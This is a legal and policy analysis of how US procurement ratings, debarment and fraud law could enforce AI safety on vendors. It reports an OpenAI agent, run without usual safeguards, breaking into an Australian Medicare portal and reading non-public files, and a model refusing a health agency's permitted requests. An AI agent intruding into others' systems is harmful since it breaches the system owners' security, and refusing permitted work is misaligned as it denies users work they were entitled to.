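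The FAR rewrite moves these rules to subpart 42.11 and widens their use. *FAR Class Deviation for FAR Part 42* (Koses, 2025) adopted the new text for the General Services Administration from 3 November 2025. The new text drops the wording that tied past performance information to choosing future suppliers, and the memorandum allows purchasing staff to use the information at any stage of buying. An official could presumably consult a rating when deciding whether to extend a contract. The rewrite also requires evaluators to include some details that they previously only had to consider including. The September batch of formal proposals covered sixteen parts, but not Part 42 (*FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*).

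The public integrity record is separate from the ratings. It contains the FAPIIS entries on SAM.gov, the website of the System for Award Management, which the rewritten rules call "responsibility/qualification reports." Besides the findings of nonresponsibility and administrative agreements already described, contracting officers must report, within three calendar days, any contract they terminate for default or cause, a final finding that the contractor supplied defective pricing data, a substantiated human trafficking violation, and a history of unjustified late or reduced payments to small subcontractors. None of these entries concerns product safety as such, but a termination for cause could follow from a dispute about what an AI model will or won't do.

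### Why many AI sales leave no rating of the developer

When an agency buys a chatbot for $1 or less under OneGov, the order is far below the $350,000 at which the agency must write an evaluation, no matter how many employees use the chatbot. The FAR expressly allows officials to evaluate construction and architecture contracts below the usual thresholds, but it has no similar sentence about software. An official could probably write an evaluation anyway, but few seem likely to take on the extra paperwork. If the vendor starts charging normal prices after the first year, a large agency's order may cross the threshold, but by then the agency may have relied on the model for a year without rating it.

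When an agency buys a model through a reseller, a cloud platform or a prime contractor, the performance evaluation generally doesn't cover the developer, because it covers "the entity, division, or unit that performed the contract or order". An evaluator might mention in the narrative that the underlying model repeatedly produced made-up information, but a contracting officer who later looked up the developer would probably not find that comment.

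Other transaction agreements are the largest gap by value. Agencies must evaluate performance on contracts as the FAR defines them, and that definition excludes these agreements. The Pentagon therefore did not have to enter evaluations in CPARS for its 2025 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. Agencies report evaluations of classified contracts under their own procedures, not in CPARS.

Together, these gaps cover much of Anthropic's early government business. According to Judge Lin's August ruling, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through partner companies' platforms since March 2025. Neither those sales nor Anthropic's direct agreements in summer 2025 clearly required anyone to rate the company.

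The court treated as undisputed that, apart from the argument over usage restrictions, Anthropic had "only ever received positive feedback" about Claude from its government customers. It cited a filing in the lawsuit, not an agency's rating. Praise that a vendor reports in litigation is weaker evidence than an evaluation written at the time, even if the government doesn't contest it.

Officials had examined Anthropic closely in other ways. The Pentagon's counterintelligence and security agency spent 18 months vetting the company before clearing it to support Top Secret work. In June 2025 the General Services Administration and the Pentagon authorized Claude for use with sensitive unclassified data under the government's cloud security program. A buyer would want to know about both, but these checks mainly concern protecting information, and a company could pass them with a model that gives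 dangerously bad advice.

### Whether the ratings cover safety

None of the six factors is about AI safety. Safety does appear in the definitions of the two lowest ratings, which list a safety deficiency report among the documents an evaluator can cite. Such reports make sense on a building site, where inspectors write them against established rules, but few agencies have anything comparable for a language model.

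An agency could still bring model safety into a rating, because it may divide the factors into subfactors and because the technical rating depends heavily on whether the vendor met the contract's requirements. If a contract required testing every new version for dangerous capabilities before agencies could use it, a vendor that skipped the tests would deserve a low rating. But the requirement has to be in the contract. Otherwise, a company could release a reckless model to the public and still earn Satisfactory or better from an agency whose own version worked as promised.

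Rewarding unusually careful vendors would be harder. For a rating above Satisfactory, the evaluator has to identify an event that benefited the government, but the benefit of good safety work is often that no incident occurs. An evaluator could point to a vendor that found a serious flaw and warned its customers early, but documenting the value of removing a flaw before release would be much harder.

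### What buyers learn from AI vendors

Buyers need to know what to ask before they can write useful safety requirements. The closest evidence comes from local government. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities between December 2023 and June 2024. They found that employees could often get free and cheap AI tools without the usual purchasing checks, because whether a purchase was checked depended on its price. One IT director said his department struggled to learn of such purchases before colleagues made them. Three of the cities had responded by creating separate AI reviews, which can cover tools regardless of price.

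Formal purchases did not necessarily produce better information. Vendors left out basic facts about their systems unless somebody asked, and some employees did not know what to ask. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor that it might give false answers. Cities also had to sign contracts before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall, and several employees regretted the terms once problems appeared. The sample is small and leans toward large cities, which probably have more expertise than most. A federal agency may have even more, but the $1 deals raise the same problem with price thresholds.

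A written questionnaire can help buyers who don't know what to ask, but vendors' answers may reveal little. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 public bodies, has a questionnaire with 23 open questions called an AI FactSheet. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) studies 39 completed FactSheets and interviews with 19 people who wrote or used them. Two reviewers scored the answers from 1 to 3 with a published rubric. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting full marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods".

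Of the 39 FactSheets, 21 gave no performance results, and 18 of those 21 mentioned some measure of performance without giving a number. Others reported figures that a buyer could not check, such as 90 percent accuracy in the company's own tests. No vendor had evaluated its system on a public dataset. Many vendors treated the form as advertising, which is understandable because the coalition publishes the answers in a searchable register. Some officials also wanted the form to serve as advertising. One said they did not care how a system worked, only whether it solved the problem.

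The vendors that Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed were mostly small firms selling applications to local governments, so the figures should not be applied to OpenAI or Google. The incentives are probably similar, though. Vendors worried about legal risk and about helping competitors, and one city privacy specialist said that a vendor had answered openly because it knew the questions were not a "gotcha". Using bad ratings or exclusion to enforce safety gives vendors a good reason to be less frank if a frank answer could lose them government business. Requiring independent tests would reduce this problem, because the buyer would depend less on what the vendor chose to disclose.

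### How a refusal can become a bad rating

Depending on the contract, a safety measure can also count as a failure to perform. If the contract includes the vendor's usage policy, a model that declines a request the policy forbids is doing what the parties agreed. Under the FAR, evaluators are not to rate a contractor below Satisfactory merely for doing no more than the contract required. But if the contract contains an any-lawful-use term and the request is lawful, the same refusal may be a failure to perform.

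The rating scale is particularly awkward for a vendor that refuses on principle to remove a safeguard. Marginal and Unsatisfactory both depend partly on whether the contractor has an effective way to correct the problem. Here the correction would be to remove the safeguard, so a vendor that thinks it is necessary will have no correction to offer, and its rating could get worse the longer it refuses. The business relations factor might also suffer, since past performance includes "reasonable and cooperative behavior". The evaluator has to support the rating with objective facts, but a string of declined requests would be easy to document.

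What a performance record shows about a refusal depends largely on whether the model or the company refused. In fall 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic that it would have to accept a term allowing any lawful use before deploying Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Declining to sign a new term is not poor performance of an existing contract, so an evaluator would have had nothing to rate. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that, under the terms already in force, the restrictions were only promises by the user. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model. The refusal that led to Anthropic's exclusion would therefore not have appeared in CPARS even if officials had rated every Claude purchase.

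Civilian contracts could create the same problem. If a contract included the General Services Administration's draft clause on vendors' discretionary policies, a refusal based on the vendor's own view of safety would be a breach, but one required by law would presumably still be acceptable. The evaluator would have to decide which kind of refusal had occurred, perhaps without knowing why the model declined.

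President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" adds a financial risk. The order sets two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. If an agency gives a vendor reasonable time to fix a violation and then terminates the contract because the vendor still hasn't complied, the vendor must pay the cost of decommissioning the model. A refusal on safety grounds does not obviously violate either principle, but an agency might argue that a model that withholds accurate information is not truth-seeking. A termination for cause would also go on the public integrity record, and seriously poor performance can be a ground for debarment.

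### The disease-control episode under two contracts

In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its staff's prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with the government and outside partners to make the model suitable for the agency's work. Government lawyers later cited the episode repeatedly in the lawsuit over Anthropic's exclusion. The court found nothing in the record to suggest that the CDC thought the model's limits were malicious or negligent, or that it was unhappy with how Anthropic handled them.

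If the CDC had bought Claude directly from Anthropic at a fixed price above $350,000, an evaluator might reasonably have scored the episode as follows.

| Factor | Contract that includes the vendor's usage policy | Contract with an any-lawful-use term |
|---|---|---|
| Technical quality | Satisfactory, if the policy covered the refused prompts | Marginal while lawful prompts failed; Satisfactory after the repair if the CDC's work had not suffered |
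| Schedule | Satisfactory | Satisfactory, or Marginal if the refusals delayed a promised service |
| Business relations | Very good is arguable, because Anthropic did more than it had to | Satisfactory, because Anthropic promptly put right its own breach |

The model behaves identically in both columns. A safeguard that makes sense for anonymous users can get in the way of a public health agency, and the repair was probably in everybody's interest. But someone reading the two ratings would think one product was worse than the other, and couldn't tell whether the original refusals were sensible.

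Models sometimes refuse requests that the vendor's own policy permits, and an evaluator could fairly call that a defect under either contract. If Anthropic had insisted on keeping the refusals, the any-lawful-use contract might have led to an Unsatisfactory rating and a termination for cause, while the other contract might simply have expired. Outside partners were involved in the repair, so the CDC may well have got the model through one of them, in which case the partner would have received any rating.

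### The attempt to record only failures

In 2025 both chambers of Congress proposed replacing the Pentagon's five-level contractor ratings with a list of failures. The proposals were part of the fiscal 2026 National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy law. *Congress Eyes 'Negative-Only' Evaluation System for DOD Contractor Performance* (Edwards, 2025) describes the House version, an amendment by Representative Elise Stefanik. Contracting officers would have recorded only negative events that materially affected the contract or the government's interests, within 30 days of verifying them. Contractors would have been able to see their scores and challenge the events behind them.

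The Senate's proposal was meant to save officials time and make the performance record system less subjective. Officials would have entered events from a list that, according to SmallGovCon's *2026 NDAA*, included defective products, late deliveries, false claims, serious cybersecurity failures, and "non-compliance with safety or regulatory requirements". Software would then have calculated each contractor's score from those events, adjusting for the number and value of its contracts.

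The explicit mention of safety, which supporters of AI safety might like, would apply only if there were a safety requirement for the vendor to break. The House version also covered failure to meet contract requirements, so a refusal under an any-lawful-use term could have counted as a negative event if its effect was material. In the CDC example, an official could have recorded the refused prompts as a negative event, but could not have recorded Anthropic's cooperation as a positive one. The adjustment for volume of business might have put newcomers at a further disadvantage, because a large defense company could spread one bad event over hundreds of contracts, whereas a frontier AI vendor might have only two or three that counted. A clean score could have meant either that the vendor had done well or that nobody had checked.

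SmallGovCon, a blog on government contracting, expected the proposal to survive because the House and Senate versions were so alike, but Congress almost certainly left it out of the law that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. PilieroMazza reports the omission in an alert on the law, although the same firm's critique of CPARS treats the proposal as enacted and cites section 867. Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* lists section 867 among the measures on investment in the defense industry, so the critique probably took the section number and wording from an earlier draft.

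Congress enacted section 824, which widens the evidence that the Pentagon can consider. The Secretary of Defense had until December 2026 to issue guidance on when officials should accept a company's commercial work as past performance, particularly for purchases with little precedent. The guidance must also cover how to verify private references, for example by having the people who give them attest that they are authentic. GovWin's *Small Business Sections in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2026) presents this mainly as help for small companies without a long record of Pentagon work. A frontier AI vendor with thousands of business customers and few rated federal contracts could benefit just as much. Its customers could probably say more about reliability and support than about safety, and the vendor would have a strong incentive to choose satisfied customers as references.

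Section 824 also calls for guidance on alternatives to past performance, such as demonstrations and tests of the technology. This part may be more useful for AI because officials could test the model they were about to buy, whether from its developer or a reseller. They could check, for example, which requests it refused and whether it gave dangerous help. But the section concerns how the Pentagon chooses suppliers, and it does not require anyone to add the test results to CPARS for the next buyer.

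## Whether unsafe conduct is a legal ground for debarment

An official cannot debar an AI vendor merely because its models are dangerous. The FAR requires a cause, and most of the causes it lists concern dishonesty or broken contracts. Under the existing rules, a vendor would be in serious trouble for lying to an agency about its safety tests, but probably not for openly and recklessly releasing a dangerous model to the public while serving its government customers well, unless the official was willing to rely on a catch-all cause.

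### The causes and the proof they need

*Subpart 9.4* lists the causes for debarment and sets a standard of proof for each.

| Basis | Conduct covered | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Conviction or civil judgment | Fraud or crime in getting or performing a public contract; antitrust violations in bidding; bribery, theft, false statements, falsified records, tax evasion and similar offenses; false "Made in America" labels; any other offense showing a lack of business integrity that seriously and directly affects present responsibility | The court's decision |
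| The official's own findings | Serious breach of a government contract, such as willful failure to perform or a history of poor performance; drug-free workplace violations; false "Made in America" labels; unfair trade practices; more than $10,000 in overdue federal taxes; knowing failure to disclose certain violations; a false certification about arms control treaties | Preponderance of the evidence |
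| Finding by the Secretary of Homeland Security or the Attorney General | Breach of the immigration rules on employment | That finding, which the company cannot contest in the debarment case |
| Catch-all | Any other cause "of so serious or compelling a nature" that it affects present responsibility | Preponderance of the evidence |

A preponderance of the evidence means something is more likely true than not. "Conviction" includes no-contest pleas and some deferred prosecution agreements. A settlement can count as a "civil judgment" if it creates liability for the wrongful acts.

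Fraud and false statements appear only in the first row. An official who believes a company lied, but has no judgment against it, must therefore use the catch-all or show that the lie also breached a contract. Suspension is easier, because adequate evidence of fraud or a false statement is enough. An indictment automatically counts as adequate evidence, as does a finding of fact or law by a federal, state or local body. Otherwise the official considers how credible the information is and whether anything corroborates it.

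The duty to disclose is mainly about money and corruption, so a hidden AI accident would not necessarily trigger it. A company risks debarment if one of its principals, such as a director or senior manager, has credible evidence of certain kinds of misconduct or overpayment and knowingly fails to tell the government in good time. The evidence must concern a federal crime involving fraud, conflict of interest, bribery or gratuities, a breach of the civil False Claims Act, or a significant overpayment, and it must be connected with a government contract. The duty lasts until three years after the final payment. On larger contracts, clause 52.203-13 also makes disclosure a contractual obligation, but an official can debar a company for failing to disclose even if its contract lacks the clause. The related ethics rules are in Part 3 of the FAR, which the FAR Council proposed to streamline in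 June 2026, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the government.

Debarment usually lasts no more than three years, but there are a few exceptions. Drug-free workplace violations can lead to five years, and a false arms control certification carries a minimum of two. An immigration debarment lasts one year, and the official can renew it. These causes have little to do with whether a supplier delivers on time, so debarment can clearly be used to enforce public policy once someone with the authority has added that policy to the list of causes.

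### From referral to decision

A case normally starts when a contracting officer, investigator or auditor refers a company to the suspending and debarring official. Schwabe's *PART 9* (2025), a markup of the old text showing the rewrite, sets out when a contracting officer must make a referral. The officer must refer a bidder that certifies it has faced an indictment, conviction or civil judgment, or owes more than $10,000 in federal tax. The officer must also refer a bidder whose public integrity record contains an entry, such as a termination for default, that seems appropriate for the official to consider. Neither requirement lists safety incidents. However, officers may consult publications, customers and subcontractors when they judge a bidder's responsibility, so a news report about an AI accident could still prompt a referral.

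If several agencies have an interest in the case, an interagency committee decides which one leads. The lead official may begin by asking questions in a "pre-notice letter", which does not exclude the company. A formal proposal to debar the company excludes it immediately. This is stricter than the grant rules, and Sacilotto writes in *A Long Overdue Update* that it is "debatable" whether there is good reason for the difference.

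A general denial does not help the company much. The company must give specific facts that contradict the notice, and must list related proceedings and affiliates. If its response raises a genuine dispute over important facts that no court has already decided, the agency must let the company appear with a lawyer, present witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. In an AI case the dispute would probably be technical, for example over what a model could do or what the company's managers had learned from its tests. The debarring official can ask another official to find the facts, and may reject those findings only if they are arbitrary or clearly wrong.

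The official can drop the case, debar the company or sign an administrative agreement. The company can also accept a voluntary exclusion, a written agreement to stay out of government business for a period. A debarment normally covers the whole company, but the official can limit it to one division or type of product. An agency worried about autonomous agents could exclude a vendor's agents and keep buying its chatbot, if the two could be separated.

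A debarring official is supposed to decide based on the record, which becomes difficult when a superior has already announced a conclusion. That problem arose in a dispute over the National Academies, the scientific advisory body. The lawyer David Robbins said in Federal News Network's *A dispute involving the National Academies* (2026) that things get complicated "when the president weighs in with an apparent conclusion". A president's post about an AI company could put the official deciding whether to debar it in the same position.

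Once there is a cause for debarment, the official weighs sixteen factors. Several concern the time of the misconduct: whether the company had effective controls, whether the wrongdoing was widespread, who took part, whether managers tolerated it, and how much harm it caused or could have caused. The official also considers whether the company investigated the matter fully, shared the results, cooperated and took corrective steps, as well as any earlier exclusions and agreements. The FAR Council added a catch-all factor in January 2025, and *FAR Council Issues Long-Awaited Final Rule* reports that the Council relied on it when declining to list more factors specific to individuals.

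An AI developer could prepare for this test well before anything went wrong by writing down its release criteria, logging what its agents do and setting a fixed deadline for reporting incidents. These steps would help to show that its controls are effective. In a suspension case, the official may consider such evidence but does not have to.

### Which AI conduct fits

The table applies these causes to five kinds of unsafe conduct, and to a refusal for comparison.

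| Conduct | Closest cause | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| False statement to an agency about safety testing | Fraud or false statements after a judgment; otherwise the catch-all | Yes |
| Concealed safety incident | Failure to disclose | Only if it involves a listed violation connected with a contract; otherwise the contract needs a reporting term |
| Willful breach of a contractual testing duty | Willful failure to perform | Yes, but the contract must contain the duty |
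| Repeated poor performance | History of unsatisfactory performance | Yes, if the agency can document it |
| Dangerous release that breaks no law or contract | Catch-all | Doubtful |
| Refusal of a lawful use | Willful failure to perform | Yes under an any-lawful-use term; otherwise only the catch-all |

Debarment is easiest to justify when a vendor lies in a bid. If a vendor told an agency that outside experts had tested whether its model could help someone make biological weapons, and no such test took place, prosecutors could treat this as fraud in obtaining a contract. A false claim in a public document is harder to connect to a contract, unless the vendor also included the document in its bid. However, California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, forbids large developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state's attorney general can seek civil penalties.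 Unless federal law displaces SB 53, a civil judgment under it might give a federal official a listed cause for debarment that doesn't depend on any government contract.

Concealment fits badly as a ground for debarment because the FAR's disclosure duty is narrow. A lawyer could argue that an AI agent's intrusion was a fraud offense the company had to disclose, since the main federal hacking statute appears in Title 18 under the heading "Fraud and related activity in connection with computers". But the statute requires a knowing or intentional act, and it is far from clear whose intention would count. The incident would also have to be connected with the award, performance or closeout of a contract. It would be much simpler for the agency to write a reporting deadline into the contract.

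A testing term must also be precise enough for an official to find that a breach was willful. If the contract said only that "the vendor shall test responsibly," the vendor could dispute what "responsibly" means. A workable term would name the tests, require them before each new version reached the agency, specify who could see the results, and set a deadline for reporting serious incidents. If the agency buys through a cloud company or reseller, the seller would have to pass these duties on to the developer, because only the developer could carry them out.

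The listed cause covers violations of a "Government contract or subcontract", and other transaction agreements are generally neither. If a vendor breached a testing duty in such an agreement, the official might therefore have only the catch-all to rely on. A commenter asked the FAR Council to address these agreements in the 2025 debarment rule, but the Council treated the request as outside the rule's scope, according to the Federal Register.

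An agency could debar a vendor for poor performance without a new clause, but it would need evidence. A vendor whose model repeatedly failed at the work it was sold to do could eventually have the "history" that the cause for debarment describes. One bad release would not be enough unless the failure was willful or otherwise very serious. Because many AI sales produce no performance evaluation of the developer, the debarring official might have to assemble that history from emails and support tickets.

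The remaining case is a dangerous but lawful release, which AI safety advocates probably care about most. The catch-all is worded broadly and does not require a crime, a breach of contract or even conduct toward the government. Suppose a company's own tests showed that a model would help amateurs make a dangerous pathogen, and its executives released it anyway to beat a competitor. An official could reasonably conclude that the same executives might ignore a warning about a model they had sold to a Veterans Affairs hospital.

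There are good objections to using the catch-all like this. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it, and most of these items involve dishonesty, illegality or failure to perform. The company would also have had no clear warning, because experts disagree about which releases are reckless. More fundamentally, debarment exists to protect the government. If a model endangers the public but the agency's own version works safely, the official has to explain what the government risks by buying it. Danger to the public may therefore be a poor argument for debarment, even though it is a strong argument for regulation. An official would have a stronger case if the company had hidden or ignored its own test results than if it had openly taken a risk that others thought unwise.

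A vendor's refusal to allow some lawful uses can fit the listed causes for debarment more easily than a reckless release can, because deliberately breaching a contract term that permits any lawful use can be a willful failure to perform. The vendor's safety reasons might persuade the debarring official that debarment was unnecessary, but the cause would still exist. The vendor could still argue that the agency was unconstitutionally punishing its views. If the contract allowed the restriction, the official would have to rely on the catch-all cause and explain why keeping to an agreed term made the vendor untrustworthy.

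### Promises outside a contract

AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

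Suppose one of the six misses the December deadline. It has broken a promise to the government but has not violated a government contract, and no listed cause covers broken promises in general. An official could invoke the catch-all and argue that a company that ignores a public commitment to the president cannot be trusted with a contract. The company would answer that both sides called the commitment voluntary, which seems the stronger argument unless the company acted in bad faith. Punishing a missed voluntary target would also discourage companies from promising much next time.

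The accord could support debarment without becoming law. If a vendor said in a bid that it had kept its promise to hire an auditor, when it hadn't, it would have made a false statement to win a contract. An agency could also copy the accord's standards into its contracts, so that failing to meet them would be a breach.

### An illustration: the Medicare breach under US rules

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Applying the US rules to this incident is a hypothetical illustration. It assumes that a US official opens a case on the basis that OpenAI sells to US agencies.

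Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based largely on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI was running an agent internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and had asked it to research medical spending. Early on 19 June the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. It then hacked the Medicare statistics portal. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that the files it accessed included non-public ones.

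OpenAI's security team reviewed billions of agent runs and had documented the incident by 12 August. The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the message the next day. OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server. The company said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, personal information or credentials.

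No court has convicted OpenAI or entered a judgment against it over the breach, so far as the published timeline shows. The portal had nothing to do with a US contract, so neither the breach-of-contract cause nor the disclosure duty fits. The FAR allows an official to attribute an employee's serious misconduct to the company, but it refers to an "individual associated with a contractor", which hardly describes a software agent. The official would have to rely on the catch-all cause and build the case on what people at OpenAI did. They ran an agent that could reach other people's systems without the normal safeguards, did not notice the intrusion for up to 54 days, and then took about four more weeks to report it.

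The basic facts should be easy to establish by a preponderance of the evidence, because OpenAI itself described the intrusion. The official would find it harder to prove who knew about it in August and why the company waited. A deliberate decision to keep quiet would be much worse than a slow investigation, and a genuine dispute over which occurred would entitle OpenAI to a hearing. An Australian government finding could be useful evidence, but it would not automatically justify a suspension, because under the FAR only findings by federal, state or local bodies do.

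Some facts count as mitigation. OpenAI found the incident through its own review, reported it and offered to brief the agency's security staff, and the apparent harm was limited. But the report was late and went to a general inbox, and the missing safeguards suggest that OpenAI's controls were weak when the breach happened. The official would also want to know whether the incident was part of a pattern. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure.

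Debarment seems unlikely on these facts. Suspension is also doubtful, because the official would have to show that the government needed immediate protection months after the event. A pre-notice letter asking OpenAI what it had changed would be more proportionate. If its answers were poor, or the other systems showed the same failure, an administrative agreement might follow. It could require safeguards on internal agents, a short reporting deadline, a named government contact and outside checks for a few years.

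A few changes to the facts would make the case much stronger. If the agent had entered a US agency's system while working under a contract with a 72-hour reporting rule, knowingly delaying the report for four weeks could be a willful failure to perform. If an executive had told that agency in late August that there had been no incidents, the official would have evidence of a false statement, and suspension would become a realistic possibility.

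### Earlier attempts to enforce policy through eligibility

Administrations of both parties have often wanted contractors to do more than deliver what they sold. In 2026 the Trump administration directed agencies to bar contractors from diversity, equity and inclusion activities, according to Law360's *Top Gov't Contracting Policies Of 2026* (2026). Older disputes, mostly over labor law, give a reasonable idea of which AI safety rules courts would uphold.

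President Obama's Fair Pay and Safe Workplaces order of July 2014 is the closest in design to a rule that would make AI vendors report their safety failures. Companies bidding for contracts above $500,000 had to disclose violations of 14 federal labor laws, and of equivalent state laws, from the previous three years, including agency findings they were still contesting. Contracting officers were to consider these disclosures, with help from labor advisers, when deciding whether a bidder was responsible.

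The FAR rule was due to take effect on 25 October 2016. The day before, Judge Marcia Crone of the federal district court in eastern Texas blocked most of it in *Associated Builders and Contractors of Southeast Texas v. Rung*. She found that the executive branch had probably exceeded its authority, since Congress had already decided when a company should lose its contracts for violating particular labor laws. She also objected that companies would have to publicize accusations that had not been finally decided, which raised problems of free speech and due process. Her preliminary injunction left in place a requirement to give workers clear information about their pay.

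Congress then cancelled the rule under the Congressional Review Act, which lets it overturn recent regulations by a simple majority, and President Trump signed the resolution in March 2017. Agencies may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law authorizes it. That ban probably does not cover a rule about AI incidents. Crone's objection to unproven accusations might still apply if vendors had to report every alleged failure, so a rule limited to incidents that the vendor itself had confirmed would be safer.

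President Clinton ordered agencies not to sign contracts above $100,000 with companies that permanently replaced striking workers, and the Secretary of Labor could declare those companies ineligible. The administration argued that long strikes and inexperienced replacements made suppliers less reliable. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down the order because federal labor law allowed employers to hire permanent replacements. The court thought the president was regulating labor relations rather than just buying goods.

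An order that excluded AI vendors for reckless releases would face a weaker version of this objection, because no comparable federal statute protects a developer's choice to release a model. The president would still need authority under the 1949 procurement statute, which allows policies that promote economy and efficiency in federal purchasing. Courts have applied it unevenly. In *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979), the D.C. Circuit let President Carter require contractors to follow wage and price guidelines. In 2022, the Eleventh Circuit found that President Biden had probably exceeded his authority by requiring contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19. A duty to test models that agencies will use has an obvious link to efficient purchasing, but the link is looser for a duty covering everything a developer releases.

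States have less room than the federal government to debar vendors where Congress has already legislated. Wisconsin imposed a three-year ban on state purchases from any company that had violated the National Labor Relations Act three times within five years. It banned Gould Inc. over violations by divisions outside Wisconsin that Gould no longer owned. In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court unanimously held that the state could not add its own penalty to a federal law that already had remedies, even if it used its spending power instead of a fine.

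California's planned suspensions over court rulings on privacy and civil liberties would be easier to defend than Wisconsin's debarment in *Gould* if they relied on violations of California law. If they relied on federal violations, vendors would probably cite *Gould*, though the Supreme Court has treated labor relations as an area where states have unusually little room. States also have more freedom when they act like an ordinary buyer. In *Boston Harbor* (1993), the Court allowed a state agency to require a labor agreement on its own construction project. By analogy, a state could more safely require tests of a chatbot it was buying than punish the developer for conduct elsewhere.

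The environmental bars have lasted because Congress wrote them. Under the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, a company convicted of certain crimes automatically becomes ineligible for contracts it would perform at the facility where the violation happened, if it owns, leases or supervises that facility. The bar lasts until the Environmental Protection Agency certifies that the company has corrected the problem. The Clean Air Act also lets the agency extend the bar to the company's other facilities. The Congressional Research Service's *Procurement Debarment and Suspension of Government Contractors* explains that statutory exclusions are often mandatory and punitive, and that agencies generally can't waive them. The FAR's ban on punitive debarment therefore limits officials, but Congress can still exclude companies as punishment.

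Congress could copy much of this for AI. For example, a company convicted of knowingly deceiving a safety inspector could lose eligibility for federal contracts involving the model concerned until an expert agency certified that the company had corrected the failure. This would avoid an argument about the catch-all and give vendors fair warning. But Congress would need to create the crime and choose the agency. It would also have to decide what the ban should apply to in place of a facility, since a developer can retrain a model, rename it and sell it again within months.

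### Cybersecurity certification as a working model

The Pentagon's cybersecurity rules already resemble what AI safety advocates want. A contract sets a security standard, the company states that it meets the standard, and a false statement can lead to a fraud case. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification started to appear in new Pentagon contracts in November 2025. Under it, a company assesses itself or is assessed by an outside body or the government, depending on how sensitive the information is. A senior official must also affirm each year that the company still complies.

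The civil False Claims Act gives those statements much of their legal force. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for government money can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so executives cannot protect themselves by refusing to look at test results. Employees who know about the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and usually receive 15 to 30 percent of what it recovers. Such insiders could be particularly valuable in AI because outsiders cannot easily tell whether a laboratory ran its tests properly.

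In March 2025, the defense contractor MORSECORP agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had reported a cybersecurity score of 104 on a scale with a maximum of 110. An outside consultant later told MORSECORP that the correct score was minus 142, but the company did not update the figure until after the government served a subpoena. An AI vendor that learned of a serious mistake in its safety results but left the old results in its bid would be in much the same position.

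Illumina's settlement is closer still, because it concerned the security of a product. The company, which makes gene-sequencing machines, agreed in July 2025 to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold agencies systems with software vulnerabilities and misrepresented their security. It did not admit liability. The Justice Department maintained that the claims for payment were false whether or not anyone had broken into the machines. Under that theory, the government could act on an AI vendor's false statement about testing before the model had harmed anyone.

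False claims can also lead to debarment. A civil judgment for fraud is a listed cause, and so is a principal's knowing failure to disclose a violation of the False Claims Act. Settlements usually leave agencies free to consider exclusion. Because the act also covers those who cause another company to submit a false claim, it can reach a developer that misled a reseller or cloud provider. The act doesn't depend on the FAR, so it can also apply to work under other transaction agreements.

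The False Claims Act is more awkward to apply to the cheap OneGov deals. Triple damages on a $1 order come to at most $3 if the government's loss is just the price, although the penalty for each false claim runs to thousands of dollars. Refusing a use is not lying, so a vendor that refuses one has little to fear from the act unless it had promised unrestricted use while secretly planning to block some requests.

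AI lacks an agreed standard to certify against. Many defense contractors must meet 110 published security requirements. Even so, they struggle to establish which information they must protect and who is responsible for identifying it, according to Kyzer (2026) in *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved*. A statement such as "We tested the model for dangerous capabilities" is far vaguer, because a company could truthfully make it after running one weak test. Fear of liability could also push vendors toward careful, empty wording, much as local government questionnaires have produced answers with little information. The accord's minimum standards could help if they are specific enough and agencies put them into contracts.

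A fraud case also depends on whether the government treats the standard as important. In *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016), the Supreme Court held that a false statement must be material to the government's decision to pay. If an agency knows that a supplier has broken a requirement and keeps paying in full, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. So if an agency learned that a vendor had lied about its tests but kept paying because it needed the model, each payment would weaken the fraud case.

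## Whether a government can bar a supplier it depends on

Officials find it hard to exclude a vendor whose model they need. Critics of US procurement have long complained that the biggest contractors are "too big to debar", which is partly true. Agencies have excluded some very large companies, but usually not for long, and they have made exceptions for things they couldn't get elsewhere. In frontier AI, a few companies sell fairly close substitutes, so the government can probably do without any one of them, but not all of them.

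### Who gets excluded

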